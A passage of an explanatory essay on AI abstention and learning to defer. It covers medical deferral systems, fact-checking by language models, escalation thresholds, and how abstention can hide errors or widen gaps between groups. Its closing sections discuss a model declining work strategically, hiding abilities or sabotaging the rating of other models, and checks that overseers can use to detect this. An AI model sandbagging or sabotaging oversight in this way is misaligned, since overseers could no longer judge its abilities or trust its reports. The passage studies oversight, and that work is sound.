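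Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if the only aim is to minimize errors, a model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. If *p* is the model's probability of being right on a given problem and *e* is the expert's, the condition is *e* ≥ *p*. If each deferral also counts as *k* errors, the condition becomes *e* − *k* ≥ *p*. This is Chow's rule with α = 1 − *e* + *k*, so the penalty for abstaining now varies from problem to problem. A model with *p* = 0.6 should answer if the expert has a 50% chance of being right. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.02, it should defer to an expert with a 97% chance.

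In the example with 1,000 problems, the model would have been right on 108 of the 240 declined problems, or 45%. Deferring these problems therefore reduces total errors only if the receiver gets more than 45% of them right. If the receiver gets 95% of the 80 familiar problems right but, like the model, 20% of the 160 hard ones, total errors stay at 200, the same as without abstention. If the receiver instead gets 60% of the hard ones right, the total falls to 136, and at 90% it falls to 88.

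Mozannar and Sontag show that estimating *p* and *e* separately and then comparing them can waste a small model's capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, which a simple classifier cannot fit. A classifier trained on both groups does badly on both. A better system would train the classifier on the smaller group alone and send the larger group to the expert.

Their own method adds "defer" as an extra label, so the model learns to answer and defer together. For each training example, the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct label, plus −log of the probability given to "defer" if the expert was right. A model that minimizes the expected loss gives "defer" a probability of *e*/(1 + *e*) and its preferred answer a probability of *p*/(1 + *e*). With *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.8, these are 0.44 and 0.33, so it defers.

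The method needs training examples with both the expert's answer and the correct one. On hard problems that nobody can label, a developer may be able to collect the expert's answers but not check which are right. A deferral rule learned from easy problems then has to extrapolate to hard ones, where both the model's accuracy and the expert's may be different.

### Deferral to doctors

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested a deferral system called CoDoC on medical images. *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC works with any diagnostic AI that produces a confidence score, without changing the AI.

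1. The developer collects cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
2. CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each score. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores, because there may be only a few dozen positive cases.
3. It defers at the scores where the clinicians do better.

The largest test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer. English screening centres have two people read each mammogram and sometimes ask a third. When CoDoC deferred some cases to these readers, the combined system detected as many cancers as the readers did alone. The number of women recalled for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

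Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial tuberculosis systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and it improved on three of them. To find out whether any rule based on confidence could have helped the other two, they allowed deferral in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted those ranges directly to the test data. Even with this advantage, deferral barely improved the two systems. These two were the most accurate of the five, and all five were already better than the radiologists.

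Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC at a US screening centre whose patients the AI had not trained on, and where it was clearly less accurate. After they retrained only the deferral rule, the AI and the local readers together did better than either alone. As few as 40 local cases were enough for some improvement. This is encouraging for problems outside the training range, but the result depended on biopsies that eventually revealed the correct answers.

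The amount of work that deferral saves varies between systems. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver damage that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early damage, so each could compensate for the other's weakness. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes a system that predicts other illnesses from patients' records. It had to pass about half of all patients to human experts to raise its F1 score on the rest from 0.70 to 0.82.

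### Deferral by language models

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied deferral in fact-checking a language model's output, a task developers already need people for. Their AI rater searched the web and judged whether a sentence was accurate, repeating this 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. The test set had 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and the human raters came from an online recruitment platform.

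| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low, so combining the two did better than either alone. Having several people rate each of 280 sentences added about 30 correct ratings. Some of that gain may be luck, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from among those that did best on the same sentences.

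The 280 deferred sentences were also harder for people, though by much less than for the AI. Subtracting them from the totals gives accuracies on the rest of about 92% for the AI and 82% for people. On the 280, the AI's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower and people's was 11 points lower. However, the correct labels came from careful human raters, so the study could include only sentences that people can verify.

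In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict the outcomes of recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate the case to a person. To separate a model's caution from its confidence, the researchers told it how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, then estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

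This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for two sizes of Qwen3.5. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the right threshold is 75%, so some models would escalate far too rarely and others far too often. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini this ratio and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%.

Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model to write out the expected cost of acting before deciding, and its decisions became almost perfect, even in a domain excluded from training. When they removed the statement about accuracy, the model made up a figure and was right only about 84% of the time. Training taught it to apply a threshold but not to estimate its chances of being right. Their cost calculation also treats the human's answer as correct by definition,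 which is reasonable for predicting human decisions but not for a problem that people may be unable to solve.

### Problems the overseer cannot check either

If a problem the model declines is also too hard for the overseer, passing it on may only replace the model's guess with the overseer's. Several alternatives exist, but each needs something that may be missing.

When a model abstains, the overseer can pass the problem to a stronger model. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a smaller language model can hand over to a stronger one partway through an answer. At each step, the system estimates whether the smaller model will succeed and decides whether to continue. This helps only if the stronger model does better on these particular problems and there is some evidence that it does. If the problems are outside its training range too and nobody can mark its answers, the overseer still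 doesn't know whether the answers are right, and is using a more expensive model. The results for tuberculosis also suggest that when the first model is already the best available, there may be no better alternative.

The overseer could also split a problem into parts that the model can handle. In the remainder task, an 80-digit string can be split into two 40-digit strings. The remainder of the whole is found by adding the remainders of the two halves, dividing the sum by 5 and taking the remainder. The seed-46 network of Goo and colleagues is right on 98% of 40-digit strings, so it would get both halves right about 96% of the time if its errors were independent. It is right only 33% of the time on the undivided string.

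Splitting works here because we know how the parts combine. There may be no obvious way to split a long proof or program, and small chances of error add up across many parts. If the model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. The overseer also has to check that the steps together solve the original problem.

Labelling a problem requires an expert who can find the answer, an experiment that reveals it, or enough time to wait for the outcome. The overseer can label a random sample of the declined problems to estimate how often the model would have been right on all of them. Labelling 100 of the 240 declined problems would show that the model would have been right on about 45% of them, give or take about ten percentage points. The overseer could then judge whether the detector was worth the answers lost.

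The overseer can take no action if there is a safe default, such as leaving a working program unchanged, but this delays or misses the benefit of acting. If each unanswered problem has a penalty of α and each error has a penalty of 1, the total penalty in the example is 68 + 240α, compared with 200 if the model answers everything. Abstaining is better if α is below 0.55, but α may be higher when a patient needs treatment immediately.

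### Too much trust in the answers that remain

Abstention can make the remaining answers look safer than they are. Suppose a reviewer checks all 1,000 answers and corrects half of the 200 errors, leaving 100. After the developer adds the detector, the reviewer looks only at the 240 declined problems and solves 80% of them, leaving 48 wrong. Nobody checks the accepted answers, 68 of which are wrong, so the total rises to 116. The reviewer handles about a quarter as many problems, but slightly more errors remain.

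The danger is greater if the model is confident in its wrong answers. Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents that gave 72% of their failed solutions at least a 70% chance of success, so a rule that sent only low-confidence work to people would have accepted most failures. An overseer can guard against this by continuing to check a random sample of accepted answers, if people can mark them.

How a system reports an abstention also affects the reviewer's judgement. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with wildlife conservation data and found that people judged deferred cases better when the system told them it had deferred but didn't show its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding unreliable advice undid part of the harm that inaccurate AI advice does to clinicians' decisions.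 But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more cases (false negatives).

Simulations such as those for CoDoC can't detect these effects, because they use opinions that clinicians gave before any deferral system existed. To find out how well a model and its reviewers work together, an overseer has to test them on cases where the reviewers know that the model has abstained.

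Jain and colleagues tried several ways of helping raters with the 280 deferred sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided raters where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, with no significant change where it was wrong. With this help, the accuracy of the whole system rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

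In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy. An overseer may therefore need to retest a working arrangement as the reviewers gain experience.

### Unequal abstention

Abstaining can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention tended to widen accuracy gaps between groups on five datasets of images and text. On MultiNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are related, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst when the model answered only half the examples. On CelebA, where a model identifies hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group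 fell as the model answered less.

A model can be confidently wrong when it has learned a misleading shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness doctors may not have discovered yet. If the model is confident in these wrong answers, a confidence threshold removes few of them.

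Jones and colleagues explain the effect using the *margin* of each answer, which is the confidence score if the answer is right and minus the score if it is wrong. At a threshold of 1, the model answers only when the margin is at least 1 or at most −1. Suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.28 and −0.25.

| | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage at a threshold of 1 |
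|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 98% | 62% |
| Second group | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The second group gets fewer answers, and a larger share of them are wrong. If the first group is much larger, average accuracy still rises, so an overseer who looks only at the average would conclude that abstention worked.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Accuracy then improved in all groups as the models abstained more. But this method requires knowing the groups during training, and on hard problems the group with poor accuracy may be a kind nobody has thought to separate out.

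Unequal abstention rates aren't always harmful. CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70 because the AI raised more false alarms than the human reader in that group. These women benefited from the extra human attention. Madras and colleagues describe the opposite situation, where the person who receives the deferred cases is biased against a group. A less biased model should then defer less often for that group. The overseer therefore needs to compare final decisions and waiting times across groups, as well as abstention rates.

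### Declining for reasons other than inability

An overseer can infer from an abstention that a problem may be too hard for the model only if the model abstained because of difficulty. A model that chooses when to abstain may have learned to avoid long tasks or certain subjects regardless of difficulty. If its training rewarded abstaining too generously, it may also decline problems that it could learn to solve, as GracefulRL's designers found with ordinary training methods.

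A model's attitude to risk also affects how often it abstains. In the contract experiment of Barkan and colleagues, many large models accepted far fewer contracts after experiencing failures, although their estimates of success fell much less. The researchers interpret this as risk aversion. Two models with the same abilities and confidence could therefore decline very different numbers of problems.

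More worryingly, a capable model might decline strategically, for instance to avoid work that conflicts with goals it has acquired, or to hide an ability its developers would restrict. The overseer would then underestimate what the model can do, even if its remaining answers were very accurate. A model that knows its limits better could still decline strategically. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict its failures is also more useful to an attacker, because a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection. Jain and colleagues warn that future models might sabotage the rating of other models' work, so passing declined problems to a stronger model isn't automatically safe.

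An overseer can test whether a model is declining problems it could solve by making it answer a random sample of the declined problems that have known answers. If it gets 90 out of 100 right, inability probably doesn't explain why it declined them, though bad calibration might. If it gets most of them wrong, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that is hiding an ability could also give wrong answers on purpose. The overseer can also check how often the model abstains on easy problems, since there is little legitimate reason to decline many of those. Neither check can be used on problems that nobody can solve.

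An overseer benefits from having a separate detector and recording its flags apart from the model's own choices. If the detector reads only the inputs, the model doesn't decide which ones get flagged, though the detector can still make mistakes. Problems that the model declines but the detector doesn't flag are then a good place to start looking for other motives.
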